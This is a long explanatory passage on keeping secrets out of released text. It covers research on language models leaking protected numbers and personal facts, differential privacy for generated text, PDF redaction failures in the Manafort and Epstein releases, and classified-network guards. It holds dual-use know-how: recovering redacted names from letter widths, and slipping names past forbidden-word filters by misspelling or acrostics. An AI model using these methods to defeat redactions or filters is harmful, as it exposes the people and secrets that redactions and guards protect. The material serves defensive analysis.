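Fairoze and colleagues think the models leaked the secret number by avoiding it. They also placed other numbers in the prompt without asking the model to protect them, and the attacker could not recover those numbers. For some models, a more emphatic instruction to keep the secret made the number easier to recover. With Opus, the attacker guessed 5% of the digits correctly after a brief instruction, no better than chance, and 64% after a long policy.

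These figures are the best results from many combinations of task and attacker, so they overstate the attacker's success somewhat, but not enough to explain an 82% success rate when chance is 1 in 10,000. The attacker also has to know how long the number is, and open-ended writing tasks revealed almost nothing about the number. Two of the smaller models leaked nothing measurable when the number had four or more digits. Both studies found that more capable models tended to leak more, so newer models may well leak more than those tested.

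The closest test to the firm's problem used personal facts instead of numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus a random selection of facts about one invented user and had it do routine writing tasks. A trained attacker then guessed whether a particular fact had been in the prompt. If the fact is present half the time, the attacker's success corresponds to about 0.40 bits of leakage. A model that only read the text for signs of the fact recovered 0.08 bits. *InferPriv* (2026) measures what recipients can infer from an assistant's messages by comparing them with messages written without the sensitive facts. It reports much more leakage through inference than through direct disclosure. Instructions to protect privacy reduced both but did not eliminate leakage through inference.

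A reviewer who approves a notice because it mentions nothing restricted could therefore miss most of the leak. To look for the rest, the firm could have its sanitizer write thousands of notices from invented memos and train an attacker on them. Fairoze and colleagues used 1,000 secrets and ten replies to each prompt, and a firm could easily do the same. Even if the attacker did no better than chance, the notices could still name a site once in every 1,000 runs. That would leak only 0.02 bits, but a firm that sent a notice every day would expect to reveal a closure about once every three years.

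## Generating text with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a reader can learn from each possible output, however rare. If a model writes "Harwick will close" in one out of 1,000 notices about Harwick, it must write the same words almost as often when another site is closing, so a contractor who reads them can't tell whether they are true.

The definition compares neighbours, which are inputs that differ in one protected item. A program M that makes random choices satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

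P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

At ε = 0, the two probabilities must be equal. At ε = 1, one may be up to 2.7 times the other, and at ε = 5, up to 148 times. Many methods add a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows a small chance that the limit fails. The guarantee holds against any attacker, including one using a method not yet invented.

### What counts as one item

A value of ε means little unless one knows whether the protected item is a word, a passage, a document or everything about one person.

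If the item is a word, the firm's memo and a copy with "Aldbury" in place of "Harwick" are neighbours, but both still contain "chilled" and "coast", which point to Harwick. If the item is the whole memo, any two memos are neighbours, even if only one reports a disruption, so the program must obscure the one fact the firm wants to release. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) describes the same dilemma for chatbots. Protecting a whole conversation takes so much noise that the answers become useless, while protecting single words rarely hides the secret, because a reader can infer it from the rest.

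A poor choice of what to protect can also make the protection look better than it is. Developers usually train translation software on separate sentences, so the sentence becomes the protected item. Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024), in *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, point out that this treats every sentence as if it belonged to a different person. In their tests, systems that protected whole documents were better at resisting attempts to identify their training texts.

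Suppose the firm treats memos as neighbours if they differ only in which site is closing and the related details. Neighbours then match on whether deliveries will be disrupted, so the notice can still be accurate. At ε = 0, the site has no effect on the notice, as delimited release requires. A larger ε relaxes that rule by a known amount.

### What epsilon buys

A contractor who thinks all 16 sites are equally likely to close can use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that it is Harwick after reading a notice y:

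P(Harwick | y) = P(y | Harwick) / (P(y | site 1) + … + P(y | site 16)).

Each of the 15 terms for the other sites is at least e^−ε times P(y | Harwick), so

P(Harwick | y) ≤ 1 / (1 + 15e^−ε) = e^ε / (e^ε + 15).

| ε | Highest possible confidence in one of 16 sites | The same, if he already thought the site 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 73% |
| 2 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 91% | 99% |
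| 10 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These are worst cases, and a program with a large ε may reveal very little. But the guarantee covers only the worst case, and at ε = 10 it is almost worthless for this secret. The ε values of separate releases also add up, so five notices that the program writes independently at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 5.

### Replacing words with similar ones

The earliest methods for text work on one word at a time. They represent each word as a point in space, with similar words close together, then move the point by a random amount and output the nearest word. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) shows the result for a restaurant review. An $8 cocktail became a $9 one and a tuna appetizer became a tuna dessert, but "dinner for two" did not change.

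Most of these methods satisfy only a looser definition, metric differential privacy, in which the limit depends on the distance d between two words:

P(M(w) = v) ≤ e^(ε·d(w, w′)) × P(M(w′) = v).

*Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* (2023) traces the idea to location privacy, where a phone might report a place near its user. Applied to text, the method makes a word hard to distinguish from similar words, but not from very different ones. It might replace "Harwick" with the name of another coastal town, which would still reveal that the original town is on the coast.

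*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) makes two further criticisms. The output must have exactly as many words as the input, so the method can't summarise or rephrase. The privacy loss also grows with every word, although this is less visible in the metric version because the growth is part of the distance. Under the ordinary definition, the memo's 31 words at ε = 1 each would give a total ε of 31. Even if the memos for all 16 sites differed only in the three words "Harwick", "chilled" and "coast", the total ε would be 3, which allows 57% confidence in one site.

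Replacing each word separately also leaves clues in the context. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) examines how language models can use those clues to reconstruct the original text.

### Paraphrasing one token at a time

Utpala and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the whole document instead. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and higher scores become higher probabilities. Their method, DP-Prompt, first clips the scores to a range from b₁ to b₂, moving any score outside the range to the nearer end. It then divides the scores by a number T, the temperature, converts them to probabilities and picks a token at random. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

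Clipping limits how much the document can matter. Swapping one document for another changes a token's score by at most b₂ − b₁, and so changes its weight by a factor of at most e^((b₂ − b₁)/T). To get a probability, the method divides this weight by the total for all tokens, which can change by the same factor. Each token therefore costs at most 2(b₂ − b₁)/T, and a paraphrase of n tokens costs

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T.

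*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of width 5 and a temperature of 1.75. These settings limit the privacy loss from a single token to 2 × 5/1.75 ≈ 5.7, which is enough to allow the contractor 95% confidence in the closing site. For 100 tokens the limit is 571, which allows confidence within about one part in 10²⁴⁷ of certainty. Even so, the model wrote only gibberish. Raising the temperature to 1,000 would reduce the limit for 100 tokens to 1, but the most likely token would then be only 0.5% more likely than the least likely. To get readable text, *DP-Fusion* had to use a range of width 50 and a temperature of 0.75, which raises the limit for 100 tokens to more than 13,000.

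Some papers report much smaller privacy losses. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) gives 118 to 165 per token for DP-Prompt, while *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) gives 1.14 to 1.6. The lower figures are based on scores rescaled from a range of −95 to 8 to a range of 0 to 1. But a model that sampled from the rescaled scores at the paper's temperatures could make no token more than about 2.2 times as likely as any other, so its text would be close to random. If it sampled from the original scores, the higher figures would apply. Even at 1.14 per token, the total for 100 tokens is 114.

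Utpala and colleagues got their best results with ChatGPT. Its paraphrases of film reviews cut an attacker's score at naming the author by 46%, or by 26% if the attacker had trained on paraphrases, and a program could still tell good reviews from bad ones. But the researchers couldn't clip the scores ChatGPT uses to choose words, because those scores weren't available. They argue that the guarantee still holds because any computer's scores have some limit, but that limit could be enormous. The results are therefore evidence that paraphrasing hides a writer's style, but not that it gives a useful guarantee. One paraphrase of a restaurant review kept the exact prices, and a paraphrase of the memo could also keep "Harwick".

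### Why one document is too few

No method can avoid this conflict if the whole memo is the protected item. Suppose a program reports only whether deliveries will be disrupted, and is equally accurate whether the answer is yes or no. Memos with opposite answers are neighbours, so the program can be right at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1) of the time, or 73% at ε = 1. To be right 99% of the time, it needs an ε of at least 4.6. A faithful summary conveys more than one such fact, so it generally needs a larger ε.

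A program can accurately describe a large set of documents as a whole while hiding each one. Suppose the firm has 1,000 memos and wants to publish how many report late deliveries. Adding or removing one memo changes the count by at most 1. At ε = 1, the standard method adds random noise with an average size of about 1, which hardly affects a count in the hundreds but would make a count based on one memo useless.

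### Combining many documents

In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models. They divided real documents into batches of about 250 and generated synthetic documents from each batch. For every token, they gave the model one prompt per document in the batch, containing that document and a request for similar text. Ordinary code clipped and averaged the scores from these prompts, so that one document could shift the average only slightly, and then picked the next token at random using the averaged scores.

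Let r be the number of tokens, c the clipping limit, s the batch size and τ the temperature. Then

ρ = (r/2) × (c/(sτ))²

ε = ρ + √(4ρ ln(1/δ)).

Amin and colleagues got good text with c = 10, s = 250, τ = 2 and δ of one in a million. At those settings, generating 100 tokens gives an ε of about 1.07. With one document in the batch instead of 250, the formula gives an ε of about 1,500. Each document belongs to only one batch, so using more batches doesn't raise ε for any document. With ε between 1 and 10, Amin and colleagues generated between 2,500 and 200,000 synthetic examples per dataset, enough to train text classifiers.

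The method also saves privacy budget on obvious tokens. If the model would make nearly the same prediction without any private document, the code uses that public prediction, and only the comparison uses privacy budget. In a test on structured film records at ε = 1, this raised the share of well-formed records from 81% to 96% and the number of records from about 94 to 893.

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) used public predictions for every token. A model's scores mostly reflect general knowledge of language, which needs no protection, so the method clips only the difference between the scores with a private document and the scores without one. These differences are about a tenth as spread out as the scores, so smaller batches are enough. The method matched the quality of Amin and colleagues' text with about an eighth of the computation.

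Vinod and colleagues tested InvisibleInk on hospital discharge summaries, using a small open model to write 1,000 invented summaries of up to 500 tokens each. The table shows how closely these resembled real ones on MAUVE, an automatic measure for which 100% is best.

| ε | 7 documents per batch | 31 documents per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 70.3% | 73.5% |
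| 10 | 72.0% | 75.0% |

The same model scored 68.6% with no private documents, so the real summaries added almost nothing at ε = 1. The clearest gains came with a guarantee so weak that a reader could become nearly certain of the firm's site. If the privacy budget is very small, InvisibleInk generates what the model would have written without the private documents. Given one memo and a strict limit, it would produce a fluent but generic memo.

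A developer can also train a model on the private documents. The usual method limits how much each example can change the model during training and adds noise to every change. The trained model can then write any amount of text without further privacy loss. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, conclude that this produces the best synthetic text if there are enough documents and computing power. However, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the noise makes text less fluent and coherent, and that differentially private methods of choosing tokens make models hallucinate more when they answer from retrieved documents.

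Invented documents are useful to researchers who want realistic data, but not to contractors who need to know what will happen. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that summarizes what people actually ask chatbots. It groups similar conversations with a private clustering method, counts keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts. A language model then writes a summary from the most common keywords, without seeing the conversations. Because access is restricted before the model writes anything, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on how the model behaves. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) points out that one conversation can have an unlimited effect on an ordinary summary. Google has used the system in *Urania* to study requests to its image generator, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026).

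Such a summary protects each document, but not a secret that many documents share. If ten memos mention that Harwick will close, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each memo weakens to ε = 10 for all ten. If 300 mention it, the summary can reveal the closure, because removing any one memo would hardly change the count. This is a serious limitation for governments, since thousands of files may mention the same secret programme.

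### Protecting only the marked passages

DP-Fusion avoids the single-document problem by protecting only part of the document. A person or program first marks the sensitive passages and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates. For each token, the model predicts once with all marked passages blanked out, then once per group with only that group restored. Code mixes each group's prediction with the blanked-out prediction, using as much of the group's prediction as a preset limit allows. It then averages the mixtures and samples a token from the result.

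Thareja and colleagues tested this on 100 of the court judgments that Pilán and colleagues had annotated, with paraphrases of up to 900 tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly each method predicts the original text, where 1 is the best score. The attacker had to pick each hidden item from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Method | ε | Perplexity | Attacker's success |
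|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full text | No guarantee | 1.03 | 63% |
| Paraphrase with marked passages removed | Not calculated | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Prompt, readable setting | 120,000 | 4.26 | 57% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 16 | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 66 | 1.43 | 29% |

The values of ε are not directly comparable, because DP-Prompt protects the whole document and DP-Fusion protects each group of marked passages. DP-Fusion clearly did better than DP-Prompt, but it barely improved on removing the passages. A language model judging which paraphrase kept more information chose DP-Fusion's over the paraphrase with passages removed 45% of the time at the strictest setting and 56% at the loosest. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger advantage for documents with more sensitive passages.

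The formal guarantee is also weak. An ε of 16 would allow an attacker to be almost certain which site the firm is closing, so the evidence that DP-Fusion protects anything comes mainly from failed attacks. With δ set to one in 1,000, DP-Fusion's formula adds 6.9 to ε before the model generates any text.

The guarantee doesn't cover unmarked passages, and in the paper's tests an ordinary marking tool missed 3.9% of the sensitive ones. If the firm marked "Harwick" but left "chilled" and "coast", DP-Fusion could reveal the site even at ε = 0. Putting those two words in different groups would violate the proof's assumption that revealing one group gives no information about another.

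### When this can replace a trusted downgrader

Differential privacy can replace a reviewer's judgment of each output when readers want patterns across many documents and each secret belongs to one document or person. For example, a hospital could publish invented discharge summaries, or a firm could publish its average salary. The privacy guarantee holds whatever scores the language model produces, so nobody needs to trust the model to withhold secrets. However, the model must not have been trained on the private documents beforehand, or even its "public" predictions could repeat them.

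The code around the model then becomes the trusted downgrader. It has to clip every score, count every token and draw properly random numbers, and small mistakes can void the guarantee. For example, many programs by default let a model choose only from its 40 most likely tokens, which improves the text. Utpala and colleagues warn that this breaks DP-Prompt's guarantee. A token that is possible for one document may then be impossible for another, which no finite ε allows. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) call such pitfalls "privacy hazards". Ponomareva and colleagues recommend attacking the output before anyone uses it, which can expose errors that the proof doesn't cover.

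People must also choose the protected item and the value of ε, and if only some passages need protection, they must mark them. Whoever runs the system sees all the raw documents. InvisibleInk needs the model's internal scores, which rules out most closed models.

None of these methods is worth using for the contractors' notice. If the firm gives the model only a yes or no about disruption, the notice has an ε of 0 for the site without any added noise.

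## Making the released file: how redactions fail

A reviewer can decide correctly what to withhold and still disclose it, because the released file can contain more than the page shows. Suppose the firm sends its contractors the memo as a PDF, with black boxes over everything except "deliveries will run late". Those words are harmless, but the file may also contain the text under the boxes, an earlier version of the page, or measurements precise enough to show which site's name fits the gap.

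### Text left under the box

A PDF stores its text separately from any shapes drawn on top. If someone covers "Harwick" with a black rectangle, the word disappears from the screen but stays in the file. A reader can copy it and paste it into another document.

Lawyers for Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, made this mistake in January 2019 in a court filing that answered prosecutors' accusation that he had lied after agreeing to cooperate. They covered several passages with boxes, but reporters soon copied the text from underneath. They learned that, according to the prosecutors, Manafort had shared polling data with Konstantin Kilimnik, an associate whom the FBI linked to Russian intelligence. The lawyers filed a corrected version, but the passages were already in the news.

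The same fault turned up in the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In November 2025 Congress gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its records on him and allowed redactions only on limited grounds. Within days of the first release on 19 December, people on Reddit and TikTok were reading covered passages by pasting them into new documents. One passage alleged that one of Epstein's lawyers had signed cheques for more than $400,000 to young models and actresses. The lawyer has denied wrongdoing.

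The department had not drawn those boxes. In *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, Cohen traced the document to the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, whose office filed it in a lawsuit in February 2021. It became an exhibit in a related case in 2022, and the department later posted the whole case file. For almost five years, anyone could have read the redacted text by copying it.

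*A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025), written for the PDF Association, an industry body, examined the 4,085 PDFs in the main release of 19 December. It concluded that the department had redacted these files correctly and that they contained no recoverable text. So the department's own method was sound, but it had republished an older file without checking it.

Bad tools cause some of these failures. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko tested 11 redaction programs and found that two left all the covered text in the file. They also searched an archive of about ten million US court documents and found 710 that still had text under the boxes, including 6,541 names.

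### Earlier versions and metadata

PDF software can save a change by adding it to the end of the file and leaving everything before it as it was. If the firm's clerk covers a name and saves the memo this way, anyone with the right tools can still recover the original page. In the Epstein files that Wyatt looked at closely, the additions were harmless. One stamped a reference number on each page.

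He did find a hidden record that ordinary PDF readers ignore. It showed which software the department had used to process the file and when. Another file still had its title, author and keywords. None of this embarrassed anyone, but an author field containing "Ruth Haddon" would give away the firm's source.

Checking programs can miss such leftovers. Wyatt used two common tools to identify the PDF version of each file in the same set. One classed 209 files as an old version and the other classed 3,817 that way, because the second tool ignored changes added at the end of a file. He advises people never to rely on a single tool.

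### The width of the gap

Even after software has really deleted a name, the width of the space it occupied helps identify it. In most typefaces, letters have different widths. "Harwick" and "Aldbury" both have seven letters, but in 12-point Times New Roman "Harwick" is about half a millimetre wider. A PDF records positions in units more than 100 times smaller than that, so a contractor with a list of the 16 sites could rule out every name that doesn't fit.

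Files made with Microsoft Word's "Save as PDF" command can reveal more. Word lays out a line using letter widths that differ slightly from those in the PDF's font. It adds up the differences from left to right and, when the total is large enough, shifts the next letter slightly to compensate. The letters of a hidden name contribute to that total, so the positions of the visible letters after the box may depend on the name under it. Many redaction programs leave those visible letters exactly where they were.

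To exploit this, an attacker typesets the line with each name on a list and discards every name that doesn't reproduce the positions of the visible text. A laptop can test about 80,000 names a second. According to *Story Beyond the Eye*, a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information on a hidden surname, enough to pick one person out of 8,000.

The researchers simulated redactions of American surnames in newspaper text, and the attacker guessed the most common name that fit. The table shows how often that guess was right.

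| Typeface, 10 point | Standard letter spacing | Word 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | 28% | 59% |
| Arial | 28% | 58% |
| Calibri | 66% | 81% |

In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the gap reveals only the number of letters, or about 2.7 bits.

Real documents were harder to attack. The researchers found 769 suitable redacted names in records released under the Freedom of Information Act and in reports by federal inspectors general. They started with a list of about seven million possible names. No name on the list fitted 421 of the redactions, usually because the document gave the name in some other form. For the rest, the median number of names that fitted was 494 in the freedom of information records and 1,081 in the inspectors general's reports. Only three redactions matched a single name.

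A redaction is easier to reverse when there are fewer candidates for the hidden text. Nine other redactions, in historical national security documents, hid countries, nationalities or an acronym, and five of these could be narrowed to one candidate. An attacker can similarly shorten a list of names by knowing that the hidden name belongs to a member of Congress, or by guessing from the surrounding sentences what sort of person it is.

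However, the method can only eliminate names. If the true name is missing from the list, other names may still fit by coincidence. The researchers estimated that this had happened in about 17% of cases. Someone who trusted the result could accuse the wrong person.

### Names that nobody covered

In March 2025 the US National Archives published tens of thousands of pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, after President Trump ordered their full release. Reporters found the Social Security numbers of living people in the files, many of whom had worked for congressional investigations in the 1970s. One was Joseph diGenova, a former lawyer for Trump's campaign. The government offered those affected credit monitoring and new numbers.

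Officials had decided that the assassination no longer justified secrecy, and in lifting that secrecy they also exposed private details. No software had malfunctioned. Ordinary de-identification software could have reduced the exposure, since Social Security numbers have a fixed pattern, although it would first have had to read the old typescript correctly.

The Justice Department's release of the Epstein files included victims' names and photographs, although reviewers had tried to protect them. Jansen, of *USA Today*, reported in January 2026 that the department had 400 lawyers and 100 document analysts checking that accusers' names were covered. By 30 January it had published about 3.5 million pages. A *Wall Street Journal* review, linked from Raw Story's *FBI security scare as it reveals own staff 'inadvertently' named* (2026), found the names of at least 43 victims.

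The FBI also exposed staff in the division that had helped to process the files. Emails it published in November 2026 show that staff had complained by 3 February and that an official identified 75 documents to take down. A week later she told staff that a bot was searching the department's website for their names. The emails also show that the FBI processed 594,365 files in one 15-day stretch, or about 40,000 a day. At that scale, even a very low error rate does harm. If reviewers left an identifying detail on one page in 10,000, a release of 3.5 million pages would contain 350 such pages.

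A name can also be exposed when reviewers redact it in one copy of a document but not in another. Emails are especially prone to this because each reply may repeat the whole conversation. *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear* (Rye, 2026) quotes the department's review protocol, which gave lawyers a "duplicate" tag for emails already contained in a longer, redacted chain. The tag should help as long as reviewers recognize the copies. The German broadcaster DW reported that reviewers had also redacted audio files inconsistently, and it found survivors' identifying details still in the official online library.

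Phang, a lawyer and journalist, sued the department in April 2026 over its compliance with the law, as The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) recounts. In November the department told the court that its reviewers had used Everlaw, a commercial platform for legal documents. Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) adds that the reviewers' instructions explained how to apply redactions in batches. Batch redaction saves time and keeps copies consistent, but it also repeats a bad decision throughout the batch. Phang complained that reviewers had even redacted one of Epstein's own email addresses.

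Everlaw offers generative AI features, and Raw Story's *Blanche's 'telling' slip-up in filing leaves door open for Epstein files release* (2026) reports Phang as saying that generative AI did the first review. According to the earlier report, it was unclear whether reviewers had used those features for the passages she discussed. Until the department's records show whether generative AI was involved, these failures are not evidence for or against language models. The judge had ordered the department to produce those records by 1 December.

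### Repairs and what they cost

The safest fix is to change the words before making the file. The US National Security Agency advises its staff to replace sensitive text in the original Word document with meaningless letters, then produce the PDF. The PDF has never contained the secret, so nobody can recover it from under a box, from an earlier version or from the positions of the letters. This method requires an editable original, which an agency won't have for a scanned archive. The page will also no longer match the original line by line, and *Story Beyond the Eye* notes that some legal rules forbid any change beyond the removal.

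If the text must otherwise stay as it is, software can round every gap to a fixed width and remove the tiny shifts in the other letters. This moves words and makes the page look worse. Covering the whole line also works, but it hides words that readers were entitled to see.

Many agencies instead turn each page into an image, which removes the text layer. In a test on ten names, this reduced the leak from about 11 bits to about 8, but the researchers warn that shades of grey at the edges of letters might reveal more. Eight bits is still far more than the four needed to choose between 16 sites. Images are also hard to search, and screen readers can't read them unless someone adds a new text layer after the redaction.

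Another option is the bracketed description that Klein recommends. In its public reports, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians puts three asterisks in place of secret words if the sentence still makes sense without them. Otherwise it writes a short summary of the missing passage in square brackets. The firm's memo might then read:

> [Internal matters.] [Deliveries will be disrupted next quarter.]

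When a summary replaces the removed text, the reader can see where text was removed and roughly what is missing. But someone has to write every summary, and each is a new statement that needs approval. A careless one, such as "[name of a coastal site]", leaks as much as a careless redaction. The Canadian committee's reports are short enough for people to write these summaries by hand, but nobody could have done so for 3.5 million pages in two months.

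Whichever repair an agency chooses, it should test the finished file by copying out all the text, searching for words that should have been removed, and using more than one tool to look for old versions. A guard at a network boundary can repeat some of these checks.

### When a model writes the text

A language model that writes a new version of a document avoids most of the mechanical failures, because its output is plain text with no boxes, gaps or earlier versions. It avoids them only if ordinary code puts that text into a newly created file. An agent that edits the original in Word may leave the old sentences in the tracked changes, as a person might.

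A model can still overlook a name, and it may make mismatched copies more common. A batch redaction covers the same words in every copy of an email, but a model that rewrites each copy separately might leave a different clue in each. The firm should find the duplicates first and have the model rewrite only one copy of each email.

Using a language model to rewrite a document creates a new danger, because the model can add false statements. Blacking out text can mislead by removing context, but it can't add anything. A model might change a delay of three days to three weeks, or attach an allegation to the wrong person when a passage mentions several. In records like Epstein's, that could ruin an innocent person. Readers couldn't notice the error because the original is secret. They also can't see where a smooth rewrite has left something out, so they wouldn't know what to appeal. Historians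 and courts often need the exact words as well.

The bracketed style could limit this if a model wrote only the summaries inside the brackets and ordinary code copied every other word from the original into a clean file. Anything the model invented would then be inside brackets, and a reviewer could compare each bracketed summary with the passage it replaced without rereading the whole document.

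## Guards and automatic filters between classified networks

A sanitized file still has to move from the secret network to one with a lower classification. Governments usually keep the two networks physically separate and put a device called a guard between them to check each item before letting it pass. Officials call the guard, together with the hardware and procedures around it, a cross domain solution.

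### An officer at the screen

ACCAT Guard, an American system of the late 1970s, connected a computer at a high security level to one at a lower level over the Arpanet. Users on either side could send mail to the other side and query its computer. A Security Watch Officer screened everything sent from the high side to the low side. If a user wrote a query in plain English, the guard's staff translated it by hand into a form the other computer could process.

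Logicon's *FORSCOM Security Monitor (FSM) Computer Program Development Specification* (1981) describes a successor to ACCAT Guard for US Army Forces Command. The Army wanted to connect lower-level sites to its part of the Pentagon's worldwide command and control system, which ran at Top Secret, without paying to upgrade every site. Tests of ACCAT Guard had also shown that some downgrading needed to be automatic to reduce the officer's workload.

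The new program divided the high computer's output into two kinds. "Fixed" output, such as a standard system prompt, could go straight to the user if it exactly matched text the program recognised at that point in the session. Everything else was "variable", and could be released only after a human screener had read it one screen at a time, accepted it and confirmed the decision. The program recorded each release in an audit trail. It also limited the commands that low-level users could send, which the designers thought necessary once some output was released without a screener reading it.

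This program was a trusted subject, and the designers hoped eventually to prove it correct. Such a proof would have shown that the screener had viewed and approved all variable output before it passed to the lower network, but not that the screener was right to approve it.

### One notice on its way out

Modern guards add many checks before and after the human one. Suppose the firm has separate High and Low networks, and a clerk wants to send the contractors a Word file containing only "Deliveries will be disrupted next quarter". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes the main functions of such a system, from which we can infer the file's route.

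The guard first ends the network connection from the High side and takes the file out of it, so no single connection runs from one network to the other. The file then crosses a data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction. If contractors need to reply, their messages come in through a separate path with its own diode and filters.

Next the guard extracts anything embedded in the file, such as the pictures, spreadsheets or other documents in a Word document, and processes each item separately. It discards whatever doesn't fit the official description of the file type and builds a new file from the rest. Tracked changes and the author's name can survive this step because they are legitimate parts of a Word file, but converting the text to a simpler format would remove them.

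The guard compares the rebuilt file with a schema, an exact description of what this kind of file may contain. For the notice, the schema might allow one paragraph of up to 100 characters and nothing else. The guard would block a file with a second paragraph.

The guard then reads the label and blocks the file unless the label is Low. If the person who approved the notice also signed it digitally, the guard can check the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the text since. Next, it searches the text for forbidden words, called "dirty words" in the field. The firm's list would include "Haddon", "closure" and the names of the 16 sites.

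If the rules require human review, a person then reads the notice. The guard has to show the reviewer any hidden content, and the reviewer has to know the subject well enough to judge whether the notice can be sent. Finally, the guard sends the file and logs the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) recommends recording who authorised each transfer, why, what was moved, when, how, and between which systems. Someone must check the complete logs of Secret and Top Secret systems at least once a month.

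A forbidden-word list is the weakest of these checks. It would stop "Harwick will close", but it would pass "Chilled deliveries to the coast will run three days late", which identifies the same site. Adding "coast" to the list would stop the second message, but it would also block a harmless notice about roadworks on the coast road. Someone who wants to leak the name can misspell it or hide it in the first letters of successive words. The Australian Signals Directorate says that a guard that handles complex formats can only slow such leaks, because there are so many ways to hide data in valid files.

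### Forms and free text

The firm could avoid most of these problems by sending a form instead of a sentence. The form would have a label, a quarter, and a disruption field that accepts only "yes" or "no", and ordinary code can check every part. If the firm sends exactly one form each quarter, at a fixed time, each form can carry at most one bit of information, even if malicious software filled it in.

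According to the security manual of New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (*Data Import and Export*, 2025), software can screen highly formatted text, such as forms, automatically because it is less likely than free text to hide data or contain classified content. The software must check the markings and confirm that each value has the right type and falls within the right range. Free text can hide data, and statements in it that are harmless on their own may become classified when combined. If software can't determine the classification, a designated person should.

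But these checks only confirm that a value is well formed. If the firm's form had a field for the affected site, "Harwick" would pass because it is a valid site name. Whoever designs the form therefore makes most of the release decision, and can make it once and carefully.

With free text, a person has to decide on each message separately. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. So human review works best for short, infrequent messages, but organisations usually want a guard for longer or more frequent ones.

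### Raise the Bar

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for guards through a programme called Raise the Bar. According to Green Hills Software, a supplier, the first version dates from 2018, and a White House memorandum of January 2022 made agencies report their progress towards meeting the requirements. Adam (2024) explains in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department presentation, that the NSA updates the requirements every year and that they apply to every guard the government operates. A guard must be on an approved list, called the baseline, before anyone can deploy it, although the most restricted networks may follow a different process.

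Vendors summarise the design rules as RAIN, for redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* interprets this as two independent filters for each type of data. A standard US government control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, defines independent filters as ones that use different code and different libraries. For example, two image filters should use image-reading software from different vendors, so that one flaw doesn't defeat both.

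myctrl.tools' *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines* describes a companion control that puts the filters in a single line to keep data from bypassing them, with the operating system enforcing the order. If the same type of data could take parallel routes, some items might miss a filter.

A guard should also be simple enough for people to examine. *Composing Cross-Domain Solutions* (Gehani and Ciocarlie, 2012) argues that filters on data moving to a less classified network need formal verification, but that one large filter becomes harder to verify as it handles more kinds of content. It builds on a design approach that breaks systems into smaller parts. Under the Australian guidance, guards should likewise be simple, with layers built from different software and critical checks that nobody can bypass. Under the same guidance, approval for one use doesn't carry over to another.

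Britain's equivalent used to be a set of 13 principles, listed in UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, including one on protection against unauthorised export. In May 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a broader approach, which Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. The older principles will stay in use for assurance in the medium term.

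X-ARBITOR, developed by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), follows many of these rules. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* describes a guard that can connect up to 22 networks and handles both structured messages and complex files such as PDFs. A central program takes apart each file, along with any files embedded in it, and sends the pieces through a sequence of filters. Cryptography enforces the sequence, and administrators can set a different policy for each flow of data. They can add a new message format by writing a schema, without changing the guard's code. Human review is also available, as it was in ACCAT Guard more than 40 years earlier.

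The X-ARBITOR guard joined the baseline after months of laboratory tests, and AFRL reports that the NSA has adopted its design as one of a limited number of acceptable patterns. This is strong evidence that the guard applies the filters and policies its operators choose, but it can't be evidence that any particular policy releases the right information.

### Whether the label is right

Guards are good at enforcing labels. The code that compares a file's label with the level of the destination network is short enough to verify, and a digital signature shows that the label is the one the approver attached. But the approver may have misread the classification guide, or may not have noticed that only one site on the coast handles chilled goods. Engineers can't verify her judgment as thoroughly as they can verify the code.

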